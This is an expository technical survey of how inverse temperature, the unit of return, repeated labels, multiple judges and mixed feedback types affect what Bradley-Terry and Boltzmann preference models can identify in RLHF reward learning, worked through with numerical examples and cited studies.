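According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard approaches treat β as a fixed parameter for the overall noisiness of the feedback. Christiano and colleagues, for example, implicitly set it to 1. This loses no generality, because the model can produce the same choice probabilities with β = 1 as with any other β if the returns are rescaled.

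Setting β to 1 chooses a unit of return but doesn't measure the judge's noise. One unit is then the difference in return at which the judge chooses the better trajectory with probability 0.731. In the running example, the returns become 3, 2 and 0.5.

Suppose a second judge values the trajectories the same way but is more careful, with β = 1 in the original units. One research team collects labels from the first judge and another from the second, and both set β to 1. The first team gets returns of 3, 2 and 0.5, and the second gets 6, 4 and 1. The second team's returns are twice as far apart, even though the judges agree about how good the trajectories are. According to *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, claims about the "right" temperature are vacuous until someone fixes the reward scale.

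If the returns are already known, the labels determine β in the units of those returns. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) multiplies the differences between clips' scores by a scaling parameter, and notes that this has the same effect as a Boltzmann temperature. The scores come from a known reward function, so the value of the parameter that best predicts the labels can be found by trying a range of values.

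### Assuming the wrong β

Suppose the judge's inverse temperature is β but the analyst assumes β′. With exact choice probabilities and no restriction on the returns, the analyst will recover

G′ = (β/β′)G + b.

The table shows the result for a true β of 0.5, with C's return set to 0.

| Assumed β′ | A | B | C | Fitted probability of A over B | Ratio of the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0.731 | 2/3 |
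| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.731 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.731 | 2/3 |

An analyst who assumes too low a β overestimates the noise and gets returns that are too far apart. Testing the model on new labels can't reveal the error, because all three rows predict the same choices.

*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) finds the same bias in rewards inferred from players' behaviour in a competitive game. The players' choices depend on the value of each action divided by the temperature, so assuming the wrong temperature gives rewards of the wrong scale.

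A wrong β can worsen the fit if the model limits the size of the returns. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much a user cares about each of several qualities of a text. It rescales the quality scores so that the weighted difference between two texts always lies between −1 and 1. Without a temperature parameter, the log-odds would also be limited to that range. The model could then never predict a choice with a probability above 0.731, whereas the judge in the running example chooses A over C with probability 0.924. Penalising large returns during training can also make the assumed β affect the fit, as the next section discusses.

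### What a prior adds

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible returns G and values of β, and multiplies each possibility's prior probability by the likelihood of the data under it. Combinations of returns and β that give the same products βG, up to an additive constant, have the same likelihood. They form a ridge in the likelihood, and the data cannot change their probabilities relative to one another.

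For example, suppose an analyst considers gaps of 1, 2 and 4 between A and B equally likely. Independently of the gap, the analyst gives β a 30% chance of being 1, a 50% chance of being 0.5 and a 20% chance of being 0.25. Unlimited labels then show that the log-odds are exactly 1. This leaves three of the nine combinations:

| Gap between A and B | β | Prior probability | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
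| 1 | 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 6.7% | 20% |

The labels eliminated the other six combinations but did not change the relative probabilities of these three. The analyst is no more certain about β than at the start. Xing likewise concludes that a prior over rewards cannot by itself make up for what the labels don't identify.

A prior on the scale of returns can make the posterior for β precise even though the labels alone cannot determine β. Suppose the prior gives returns a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and only weakly constrains β. The analyst then collects enough comparisons of 1,000 trajectories to determine their products βG up to an additive constant, and finds that these products have a standard deviation of 0.5. The posterior will put β very close to 0.5, with an uncertainty of only about 2%, because the prior has fixed the unit of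 return. If the prior had assumed a standard deviation of 10 for the returns, the same comparisons would have put β close to 0.05, with the same relative uncertainty.

Shen and colleagues put priors on both the weights and the temperature. The labels can determine the temperature in their model because the model requires the weights to add up to 1. As they point out, multiplying the weights and the temperature by the same number would otherwise leave the choice probabilities unchanged.

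### Noise and the number of labels

Changing the β that an analyst assumes only changes the unit of return, whereas changing how noisy the judge is changes the choice probabilities, and therefore how many labels the analyst needs.

Suppose we know β and want to estimate the gap of 2 between A and B with a standard error of 0.2, or 10% of the gap. At β = 0.5, the information per label is 0.049, so we need about 1/(0.2² × 0.049), or 510 labels. If the judge's noise doubles, so that β = 0.25, the probability of choosing A falls to 0.622 and the information per label falls to 0.015, so we need about 1,700 labels.

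If we instead describe the original judge with a gap of 4 and β = 0.25, the information per label is also lower, at 0.012. But a 10% standard error is now 0.4, so we still need about 510 labels. The new unit does not change the relative precision.

Noise also makes it harder to find out which trajectory is better. Xing considers a judge with no bias towards either option and a gap that is either δ or −δ. For any test that gives the wrong answer with probability at most α, the number of labels must be at least

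4(1 − 2α)² / (βδ)².

Halving β quadruples this minimum, while changing the unit leaves it the same because the product βδ doesn't change.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested how noisier labels affect a method for correcting a flawed reward function. A person writes an initial reward function, and the method uses comparisons of full trajectories to learn a correction for each transition. The agent's task in this test was to water tomatoes in a small grid world. The initial reward function has a loophole, because visiting a sprinkler makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not.

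A simulated judge sampled labels from the Boltzmann model using the true returns and a temperature T = 1/β, which was set to 1 in the other experiments. Raising T to 1.1 did not affect the trained agent's performance, measured by the true reward function, but doubling T made it worse.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain that doubling the temperature has the same effect on choices as halving every return difference. If the judge labels a pair correctly 90% of the time at T = 1, the log-odds of a correct label are log 9, or about 2.2. Doubling T halves the log-odds to log 3, or about 1.1, so the judge is right only 75% of the time. If T rose only to 1.1, the judge would still be right 88% of the time.

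The worse performance is probably due at least partly to noisier answers, which provide less information when the number of labels is limited. The change of unit alone would not explain it, because with unlimited labels and no restriction on the correction, doubling T would halve the fitted returns and the same behaviour would still be best.

The unit may also have contributed, because this method adds its correction to an initial reward function of fixed size. The fitted model has no temperature parameter, so at T = 2 the best-fitting returns are half the true ones, and the correction would have to reduce even initial rewards that are right. But the training loss penalises corrections to trajectories in pairs that the initial reward function already ranks correctly. This penalty fades over successive rounds. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from the loss of information. Giving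 the fitted model the same temperature as the simulated judge would remove the mismatch in units but leave the labels just as noisy.

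## What repeated comparisons of the same pair add

In the last two sections, we assumed that we know every choice probability exactly. Real datasets contain individual labels, often only one per pair. A single label shows which trajectory the labeler preferred, but not how strongly.

### What a noiseless order contains

Suppose a judge who never makes mistakes compares A with B, B with C and A with C. The labels show that A is best and C is worst. Returns of 6, 4 and 1 fit these labels, but so do 6, 5.9 and 1, or 1,000, 2 and 1. The labels give only the order of the returns, which is ordinal information. Cardinal information would also include the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that A's lead over B is two thirds of B's lead over C. Repeating the comparisons adds no information, because this judge always gives the same answers.

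Cardinal information matters when an agent has to take risks. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky action that is equally likely to win some positive amount or lose 10. A noiseless judge who compares the three outcomes prefers winning to safety and safety to losing, however large the win is. The judge therefore gives the same labels whether the win is worth 9 or 11, even though the safe action is best in the first case and the risky action is best in the second.

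Skalse and colleagues study how far a noiseless order of trajectory fragments determines step rewards when returns are discounted sums. Their Theorem 3.10 assumes that the judge compares all possible fragments. In every environment, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, or changing the rewards of impossible transitions, preserves the order. Any other change that preserves the order must at least keep the same ranking of possible transitions by reward and keep zero rewards at zero.

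The remaining ambiguity between these bounds depends on the environment. In one of their examples, the agent takes a single step with a positive reward and then stays in a state where every reward is zero. The judge prefers every fragment that includes the rewarded step to every fragment that doesn't, whether the reward is 1 or 1,000. In another example, the agent stays in one state and chooses between actions with rewards of 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the better action once gives the same return as taking the worse action twice, so the judge ranks them equally. This tie determines the ratio between the rewards, leaving only their scale undetermined.

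Even without an exact tie, a noiseless judge can reveal information about reward ratios if returns are sums. Suppose there is no discounting, and the judge prefers two steps of action A to three steps of action B, but prefers five steps of B to three steps of A. The reward for A must then be between 1.5 and 1.67 times the reward for B. If the return can be any function of the whole history, a noiseless judge reveals only the order of the returns.

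For full trajectories from starting states, Theorem 3.11 shows that the noiseless order does not change under k-initial potential shaping, multiplication of all rewards by a positive constant, or any change to the rewards of unreachable transitions. Other changes also preserve the order in some environments, and Skalse and colleagues leave the full list as an open problem.

Boltzmann comparisons with a known β leave less ambiguity than noiseless ones, because the judge's mistakes carry information about the size of the gaps in return. Skalse and colleagues point out that this depends on having infinite data, with many labels for each pair.

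With limited data, noise can do more harm than good. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found in experiments that when preferences were noisy, the reward models still predicted new comparisons accurately, but agents trained on them performed much worse.

### From win shares to gaps

Suppose the judge in the running example compares A and B n times, independently. The share of labels that favour A estimates the choice probability p, and the log-odds of that share estimate β(G(A) − G(B)). The share has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much, so the standard error of the log-odds is about

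1/(p(1 − p)) × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1/√(np(1 − p)).

If A is preferred with probability 0.731, the log-odds are 1, and 100 labels of the pair estimate them with a standard error of about 0.23. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44, so 100 labels are enough to show that A is better but give only a rough estimate of the gap. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

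Larger gaps have larger standard errors. For A and C, with log-odds of 2.5, 100 labels give a standard error of 0.38. But this is a smaller fraction of the gap, 15% instead of 23%. Relative precision is best when the log-odds are about 2.4 and gets worse above that. At log-odds of 6, the judge makes a mistake only about once in 400 labels, so 100 labels will usually contain no mistakes.

Enough repeated labels can also settle the risky choice from Knox and colleagues' example. The risky action is best if winning beats safety by more than safety beats losing. If the win is worth 11 and β is 0.1, the log-odds are 1.1 for winning over safety and 1 for safety over losing, or probabilities of 0.750 and 0.731. We would need about 4,200 labels for each of the two pairs before the difference between their log-odds reached two standard errors.

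Repeating a comparison without limit would give its exact log-odds, but the log-odds determine only the product of β and the gap in return. The risky choice doesn't depend on the unit of return, because changing the unit multiplies both of its gaps by the same number.

Repeated labels for several pairs also make it possible to test the logistic curve itself, as the section on Thurstone models and other link functions explains.

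### Magnitudes from one label per pair

Most datasets for training language models contain few repeats. Each response typically appears in only one comparison, so there are half as many labels as responses. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public leaderboard that ranked 130 chatbots using more than 1.7 million comparisons, with each chatbot appearing in over 26,000 on average. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that without repeats, standard methods have to learn the strength of preferences entirely by generalising from one comparison to another.

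One label per pair can be enough to estimate scaled return differences if the model describes different trajectories with the same parameters. Suppose the model assumes that a trajectory's return is w times the number of coins the agent collects. A judge labels 100 different pairs once each, and in every pair one trajectory has exactly one more coin than the other. Under this model, the 100 labels are equivalent to 100 repeated comparisons of one pair. If the judge chooses the trajectory with the extra coin in 73 pairs, the estimate of βw is log(73/27), or about 1.

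To do this, the model must assume that an extra coin always adds the same amount to the return, that the judge is equally noisy in every pair, and that nothing else about the trajectories matters. The labels could look the same even if these assumptions were wrong. For example, if the judge always chose the extra coin in 46 of the pairs and guessed in the other 54, we would again expect 46 + 27 = 73 choices of the extra coin. We could detect this by repeating each comparison, because the labels would be unanimous for 46 pairs and evenly split for the rest.

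Guarantees for neural networks need similar assumptions. Sun and colleagues prove that a network's predicted choice probabilities converge to the true ones if, among other conditions, the true reward is a smooth function of a numerical summary of the prompt and response. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a bound on the error in learned return differences. The proof assumes that the model can represent the true returns, that the returns it can represent are bounded, and that the comparisons connect the items well enough.

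In one test on synthetic data, a network had to learn scores between −1 and 1 for 16 possible responses in each of 16 contexts, which allows 1,920 different comparisons. With 2,048 labels, or about one per comparison, the typical error in the scores was 0.19, so sharing parameters gave some information about magnitudes even with very few labels per pair. With 131,072 labels, the error fell to 0.10.

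### Unanimous labels

If a judge chooses A over B in all n labels, the likelihood is qⁿ, where q is the probability of choosing A. This is highest at q = 1, which requires an infinite gap. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) discusses a player who wins all five of five games, and describes the infinite estimate as faithful to the likelihood but rarely satisfactory as a prediction.

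Repeated labels of the same pair can be unanimous without a huge gap. In the running example, the true log-odds are 2.5, but the judge would still choose A over C five times in a row with a probability of about 67%. Unanimous labels give a lower bound on the gap. With 95% confidence, the log-odds are above 0.2 after five unanimous labels and above 3.5 after 100.

Comparisons with other trajectories can make the estimate finite. L. R. Ford Jr. gave the exact condition in 1957. If each label is drawn as an arrow from the winner to the loser, finite maximum-likelihood returns exist, and are unique up to an added constant, if and only if we can follow the arrows from every trajectory to every other. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (Yan, 2014) gives the equivalent condition that, however we divide the trajectories into two groups, each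 group must contain a trajectory that has beaten one in the other group.

For example, suppose the judge always chooses A over C but sometimes chooses B over A and C over B. Arrows then lead from C to B and from B to A, so the estimated gap between A and C is finite. If C loses every comparison, no arrow leaves C, and its estimated return falls without limit. If the judge follows the Boltzmann model, C will eventually win a comparison as more are made. More labels therefore solve this problem, but they don't resolve the ambiguity between β and the unit of return.

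Models with shared parameters can also have infinite estimates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* relates Ford's condition to separation in logistic regression. Separation occurs when some setting of the model's parameters ranks every labelled pair correctly. Doubling all the returns then makes every label more probable, and we can keep doubling them. A neural network flexible enough to rank all its training pairs correctly therefore has no finite best scale, and the scale of its returns depends on how training limits them.

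One way to limit them is to penalise large gaps. Fix β at 1, let Δ be the gap between A and B, and choose the Δ that minimises

m log(1 + exp(−Δ)) + (n − m) log(1 + exp(Δ)) + (λ/2)Δ².

Here m of the n labels favour A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For five unanimous labels, setting the derivative to zero gives 5/(1 + exp(Δ)) = λΔ. The table shows the solution for two values of λ and the results for two larger sets of labels.

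| Labels favouring A | Gap without a penalty | Gap with λ = 1 | Gap with λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 1.18 | 2.82 |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 3.36 | 5.25 |
| 73 of 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

With five unanimous labels, the gap is 2.4 times as large under the weaker penalty as under the stronger one. The choice of penalty still matters a lot with 100 unanimous labels, but it hardly matters when the judge's labels are split.

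With a penalty on returns, the assumed β also affects the model's predictions. If we assume β = 0.5 instead of 1 and keep λ = 0.1, five unanimous labels give a gap of 3.58, so the log-odds are 1.79. The predicted probability of choosing A falls from 0.944 to 0.857. Knox and colleagues note that a temperature parameter is useful in such cases because it changes the choice probabilities without affecting the other terms in the loss.

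Some methods add imaginary labels instead. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) uses a prior that is equivalent to giving each competitor one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. If both are against an opponent with a return of zero, five unanimous labels for A over B give log-odds of 2.2.

Yan's method adds a small number ε of wins in each direction to every pair that has been compared. In an example with four competitors, only a single win linked two groups. The estimated log-odds for that pair rose from 0.7 with ε = 1 to 6.9 with ε = 0.001, but the ranking stayed the same. An older method, which also adds ε to pairs that were never compared, produced different rankings for ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.5.

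Without a penalty or prior, the length of training can determine the scale. If we fit the gap to unanimous labels by gradient descent, it grows roughly with the logarithm of the training time, so training for ten times as long adds about 2.3. If the model caps the gap at 4, the estimate will end up at 4.

### One noisy judge or many who disagree

Researchers often collect repeated labels from different people. Suppose 73% of people always prefer A to B and 27% always prefer B to A. If each label comes from a new, randomly chosen person, about 73% of labels will favour A, so the log-odds will be about 1. The pooled labels look like those of one noisy judge with a return gap of 2 and β = 0.5, although each person's preference is perfectly consistent.

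These log-odds measure how many people prefer A, which may have little to do with how strongly they prefer it. Suppose we could put everyone's returns on a common scale, and A's supporters consider it better by 1 while B's supporters consider B better by 5. B's average return would then be higher by about 0.6, but a model fitted to the pooled labels would give A the higher return. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that agreement between annotators is often a noisy and confounded indicator of how strong a preference is.

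To distinguish noise from disagreement, researchers need to record who gave each label and ask the same people about the same pair at least twice. They should separate the repeats with other comparisons and swap the positions of the two trajectories. Otherwise, people may repeat their earlier answers from memory and look less noisy than they are.

| Population | Labels favouring A | Two labels from different people match | Two labels from the same person match |
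|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A with probability 0.73 | 73% | 61% | 61% |
| 73% always choose A, 27% always choose B | 73% | 61% | 100% |

Two labels each from a few dozen people would be enough to distinguish these populations, whereas one label each from a million people would not. Populations with a mixture of noise and disagreement fall between these two cases. The variance of the choice probability across people is half the difference between the rate at which two labels from the same person match and the rate at which two labels from different people match.

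Separating noise from disagreement still doesn't determine the unit of return. If someone always gives the same answer, more repeats show only which trajectory that person prefers. Repeats from a person whose answers vary don't determine the unit either, so we can still rescale each person's returns separately. Even unlimited labels from every person therefore couldn't show whether B's supporters care five times as much as A's.

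## Judges and comparisons with different temperatures

We cannot separate noise from the unit of return using one person's labels, and each person may use a different unit. But if several judges share one return function and differ only in how noisily they apply it, we can infer from their labels how noisy each judge is relative to the others.

### The ratio of two judges' temperatures

Let a hasty judge have inverse temperature β₁ and a careful judge β₂. Both compare A with B many times. Their log-odds are β₁(G(A) − G(B)) and β₂(G(A) − G(B)). As long as the two returns differ, we can divide one by the other, and the gap in return cancels:

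(careful judge's log-odds) / (hasty judge's log-odds) = β₂/β₁.

Say the hasty judge has log-odds of 1 for A over B and 1.5 for B over C, as in the running example, and the careful judge has log-odds of 2 and 3. The careful judge's log-odds are twice the hasty judge's for both pairs, so the careful judge's β is also twice as high.

These labels don't determine either judge's inverse temperature β. Gaps of 2 and 3 fit the labels if the judges' β values are 0.5 and 1, and gaps of 4 and 6 fit if they are 0.25 and 0.5. With n trajectories and m judges, exact choice probabilities determine the n − 1 gaps and m inverse temperatures except for one common factor.

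The second pair also tests the assumption that the judges share a return function. If the careful judge's log-odds for B over C were 4, the two ratios would be 2 and 2.67, and no shared return function would fit. But the test can't distinguish the careful judge from one who is as noisy as the hasty judge and cares twice as much about everything, because both would give the same labels. We can attribute the ratio to a difference in noise only if we assume that the judges' returns have the same unit.

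Estimating the ratio takes many labels. If each judge labels A and B 100 times, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.55.

*Relatively Rational*, a 2024 workshop paper, reports that choices identify these ratios without separate calibration data if the judges have the same utilities. The idea of estimating returns and reliability together is older. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2013 model, Crowd-BT, in which each worker reverses the Bradley-Terry answer with some fixed probability, and a 2020 model by Jin and colleagues that multiplies return differences by a separate β for each worker.

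Shejole and colleagues use the second model and choose the common factor by convention. They centre the returns on zero, scale them to a root mean square of 1, and rescale every β to compensate. In the running example, the returns become 1.14, 0.16 and −1.30, and the judges' inverse temperatures become 1.03 and 2.05.

Ignoring the difference between judges can make good labels look inconsistent. Suppose an analyst pools equal numbers of labels from the two judges without recording who gave which. The probability of A over B is then the average of 0.731 and 0.881, which gives log-odds of 1.42. The pooled log-odds are 2.04 for B over C and 3.15 for A over C. Since 1.42 and 2.04 add up to 3.46 rather than 3.15, no returns fit the pooled labels exactly, although each judge follows the Boltzmann model perfectly.

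### Which comparisons the judges must share

Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove a theorem for any number of judges. After excluding judges who answer at random (β = 0), the theorem requires that the comparison graph be connected and that a chain of overlaps link all the remaining judges. Two judges overlap if they both compared the same two trajectories and those trajectories have different returns.

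The proof starts with two settings that give the same choice probabilities. For each judge, β times the gap must be the same in both settings, so the gaps of all pairs that the judge labelled are multiplied by the same factor, a, in the second setting. If another judge labelled one of the same pairs, that judge's factor must also be a, because the pair has only one gap in each setting. Chains of such overlaps connect all the judges, so they all have the same factor. Adding up gaps along paths in the comparison graph then gives G′ = aG + b, with every β divided by a.

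If the judges have no pair in common, their comparisons may not determine even the ratio of two gaps. Suppose the hasty judge compares only A with B, with log-odds of 1, and the careful judge compares only B with C, with log-odds of 3. Gaps of 2 and 3 fit if the inverse temperatures are 0.5 and 1, but gaps of 2 and 6 fit if both are 0.5.

The overlap condition is stricter than necessary. If the hasty judge compares A with B and B with C, and the careful judge compares only A with C, they share no pair. But the hasty judge's log-odds sum to 2.5 for A over C, and the careful judge's are 5, so the ratio is again 2.

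In their robot experiments, Hosseini and colleagues give each simulated judge a separate set of pairs. A single neural network predicts all the returns, so each judge's labels also change the predictions for trajectories that only other judges saw. They point out that this helps training but that their theorem doesn't cover it.

### Judges who answer backwards

The models of Shejole et al. and Hosseini et al. allow β to be negative. A judge with β = −0.5 chooses B over A with probability 0.731, perhaps out of malice or after misreading the instructions. A judge who is reliably wrong is still informative, because we can reverse the answers.

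If β can be negative, the factor a in the theorem can be negative too. Multiplying all the returns and every β by −1 leaves every choice probability unchanged. Three reliable judges and one who answers backwards therefore give the same label probabilities as one reliable judge and three who answer backwards, with all the returns negated, so we can't tell even from unlimited labels whether A is the best trajectory or the worst.

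Hosseini and colleagues fix the common scale by setting the largest β to 1 in absolute value, which leaves the sign and the offset undetermined. They choose the sign by assuming that reliable judges outnumber backwards ones. Training starts with equal trust in every judge and a predicted return of zero for every trajectory, so the first update follows the majority.

This was tested on simulated labels with four judges and 500 trajectories, and each test was repeated 200 times. The table shows how often training found the right direction.

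| Judges | Starting from zero returns | Starting from large random returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 backwards | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 backwards | 0% | 62.5% |

The starting point decides the direction because the labels cannot. Starting from zero works only if the assumption about the majority is true.

When it is true, reversing a judge's answers can help a lot. In a simulated robot task called Sweep-Into, with one backwards judge among four, this method succeeded about 85% of the time. A method that trusted all four judges equally had a success rate near zero.

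### When β differs from pair to pair

So far, each judge has had a single β for all comparisons. But people may find some comparisons much harder to judge than others of equal importance. Xing contrasts a pair of answers that are about equally good with a pair in which one answer has a serious flaw that is hard to notice. People may split almost evenly on both pairs, so a Bradley-Terry model would assign both a small difference in return.

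Xing therefore gives every pair its own β and its own η, the tendency to choose one option regardless of return. The log-odds of choosing A over B are then η + β(G(A) − G(B)). Proposition 3 describes which returns fit a given set of choice probabilities.

If η is free, any returns can fit the observed log-odds. For instance, with β = 0.5, returns of 1 for A and 4 for B contribute −1.5 to the log-odds, and adding η = 2.5 gives the observed value of 1. We would then conclude that B is better and that people choose A for some reason unrelated to the returns.

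If η is zero, any returns fit that put each compared pair in the order given by the majority, with an exact tie wherever the votes are evenly split. We can set

β = (log-odds for A over B) / (G(A) − G(B)),

which is positive whenever the majority chooses the trajectory with the higher return. In the running example, returns of 6, 5.9 and 1 fit if β is 10 for A and B, about 0.31 for B and C, and 0.5 for A and C. If each pair can have any positive β, then unlimited repeats of noisy comparisons give only the order of the returns, just as a noiseless judge would.

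*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes a β that depends on the context, with lower values where cognitive biases are likely to distort people's judgments. Because of Proposition 3, comparisons alone can't confirm such values, so they need support from another source, such as a theory of when people are biased.

### Correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Analysts usually fit one β to all pairs. If the true β varies, the fitted returns can be in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. Xing gives an example with no default tendency and three items whose true returns are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. People easily see that B is better than C but have trouble seeing what makes A better than either.

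The table uses one version of the example, in which β ranges from 0.2 to 2. The last column shows the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model with a single β, assuming unlimited labels and an equal number of comparisons for each pair.

| Pair | True gap | β | Log-odds | Probability of the first | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 | 0.728 |
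| B over C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.752 |

With β fixed at 1 and C's return fixed at 0, the fitted returns are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B. The model therefore ranks B first, even though A wins most of its comparisons with B and most of its comparisons with C.

We can see why by looking at small log-odds, for which maximum likelihood is approximately the same as least squares. Divide all the log-odds by 0.4, so that they are 1, 1 and 5, and let x and y be the fitted returns of A and B in these units. The fit minimises

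(x − y − 1)² + (x − 1)² + (y − 5)².

Setting the derivatives to zero gives 2x − y = 2 and 2y − x = 4, so x = 8/3 and y = 10/3. The large log-odds for B over C pull B's return towards 5, the small log-odds for A over C pull A's towards 1, and together they outweigh the direct comparison of A with B.

The ranking also depends on which pairs people compare most often. If the dataset in the table had twice as many comparisons of A with B as of every other pair, the same model would rank A first. More labels in the same proportions would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong order.

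A single unknown β cannot change the order of the fitted returns, because it changes only their unit. The log-odds in the example fail the loop test from the section on offsets, since their sum around the loop is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 instead of zero. An analyst who ran the test would know that something was wrong, but not which β values were responsible.

If different people label different pairs, β can vary between pairs because it varies between judges. Xing analyses an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices between two rotated bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the gaps are known and the labels determine each participant's β in units of those gaps. The values range from 0.45 to 2.70, a factor of six. This spread is just enough to reverse the order of A and B in the three-item example if the least sensitive participant labels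 both of A's comparisons and the most sensitive one compares B with C.

We can avoid this kind of error if the dataset records who gave each label and the judges' comparisons overlap, because we can then estimate a β for each judge. Knowing who gave the labels doesn't help if β varies between pairs for the same judge.

### A test on Chatbot Arena votes

Xing also tested whether any scores can explain votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The items are the models, so each vote counts as a comparison between two models regardless of the prompt.

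The original data had 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removed ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. The largest connected group had 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Scores for 32 models have 31 free differences, so the log-odds of the 74 pairs could depart from a Bradley-Terry model in 43 independent ways.

The test splits the observed log-odds into a part that scores can reproduce and a cyclic remainder. The remainder made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds, weighted by the number of votes. Some of this would appear by chance, because each pair has a limited number of votes. To estimate how much, Xing fitted a Bradley-Terry model and simulated new votes from it 2,000 times. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely 4.2% or higher (p = 0.008).

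This is good evidence that no set of scores fits these votes exactly, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for sampling noise, the best-fitting scores lose about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. No single loop of three models stood out. The result held when the minimum number of votes per pair was 50 or 200, but it weakened to p = 0.06 when ties counted as half a win for each side.

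The test does not show that attention is the cause. Xing cautions that the votes combine many prompts and many people, which alone can produce a cyclic remainder. Pooling the hasty and careful judges produced one above, even though they agreed about every return. People who disagree about which model is better could also produce one, as could models that are good at different kinds of prompts. The analysis is also limited to the pairs the website selected.

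### Combining comparisons with demonstrations

Researchers can also infer returns from other kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations, in which a person performs the task. Jeon and colleagues treat a demonstration as a Boltzmann choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced, with probabilities proportional to exp(βG). An emergency stop is likewise a choice among the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. Performing a task can be much harder than judging it, so each kind of feedback may have its own β.

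If nothing else restricts the returns, a wrong β for a single kind of feedback changes only the unit of the returns. With two kinds, a wrong ratio between their β values can change which trajectory is best. Suppose that in comparisons, people prefer a route with an extra coin, with log-odds of 0.5. In demonstrations, they choose a dry route over an otherwise identical one with a puddle, also with log-odds of 0.5. Comparisons have β = 1, but demonstrations have β = 0.25 because the controls are awkward. The table shows the value of a route with two extra coins and one puddle.

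| Assumed β (comparisons, demonstrations) | Value of a coin | Cost of a puddle | Value of the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.25 (correct) | 0.5 | 2 | −1 |
| 0.5 and 0.125 (both halved) | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| 1 and 1 (wrong ratio) | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.5 |

The route remains a bad choice if we halve both β values, but it looks like a good one if we assume they are equal, because we then mistake clumsy demonstrations for indifference to puddles. If the demonstrations also showed how much people value coins, the two kinds of feedback would overlap, and we could estimate the ratio of their β values as we did for two judges.

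*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the assumed β matters. Simulated people gave demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops in small grid worlds where the reward depended on the colours of the cells. A robot first estimated β from feedback about reward functions it already knew, then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback.

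With a single kind of feedback, the fitted β worked much better than a default of 1 when people were very noisy, and almost as well as the true β. Using the wrong β did more than rescale the reward here, because the robot chose among 1,000 candidate reward functions and had little data relative to its prior. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, because a robot with too high a β treats a person's mistakes as strong evidence against the true reward function.

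In a test with all three kinds of feedback, β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. The robot used β both to choose the most informative question and to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues replaced the correct values with the default in one role at a time. In this test, correct values mattered most for choosing questions. A robot that assumes β = 1 throughout overestimates what it will learn from demonstrations and asks for too few comparisons. In another test, where the default was too high for every kind of feedback, the values used to interpret answers also had a significant effect.

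In a user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the results from demonstrations and made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose between the two types of feedback. Seven people are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and the method requires people to adopt an assigned reward function.

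Later work often treats demonstrations as comparisons instead. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) represents both preferences and demonstrations as orderings of trajectories, partly because a demonstration would otherwise be a choice from a huge, possibly infinite set. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) treats demonstrations as preferred to random behaviour and assumes an infinite β in its baseline experiments. If the feedback really has no errors, there is no ratio of β values to get wrong, but the sizes of the gaps between returns must then be inferred from something other than people's mistakes.

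*MAVRL* (2026) reports that demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops each provide information that the others lack. In a grid world, demonstrations gave precise estimates along the expert's path but little information about other places, while stops mainly identified bad regions. The combination closely recovered the true reward function. This supports combining kinds of feedback, though it doesn't measure how much a wrong ratio would harm the estimate.

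Even feedback of one kind may need more than one β. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot collects some demonstrations without guidance, then asks for more after directing the person's attention to features it is unsure about. The model has one reward function but a separate "rationality vector" for each set of demonstrations, describing how much attention the person pays to each feature. If each entry of the vector multiplies the weight of one feature, the demonstrations identify only the products. A feature the person ignored would then look the same as one they didn't care about, unless we assume they pay full attention to a feature once the robot has pointed it out.

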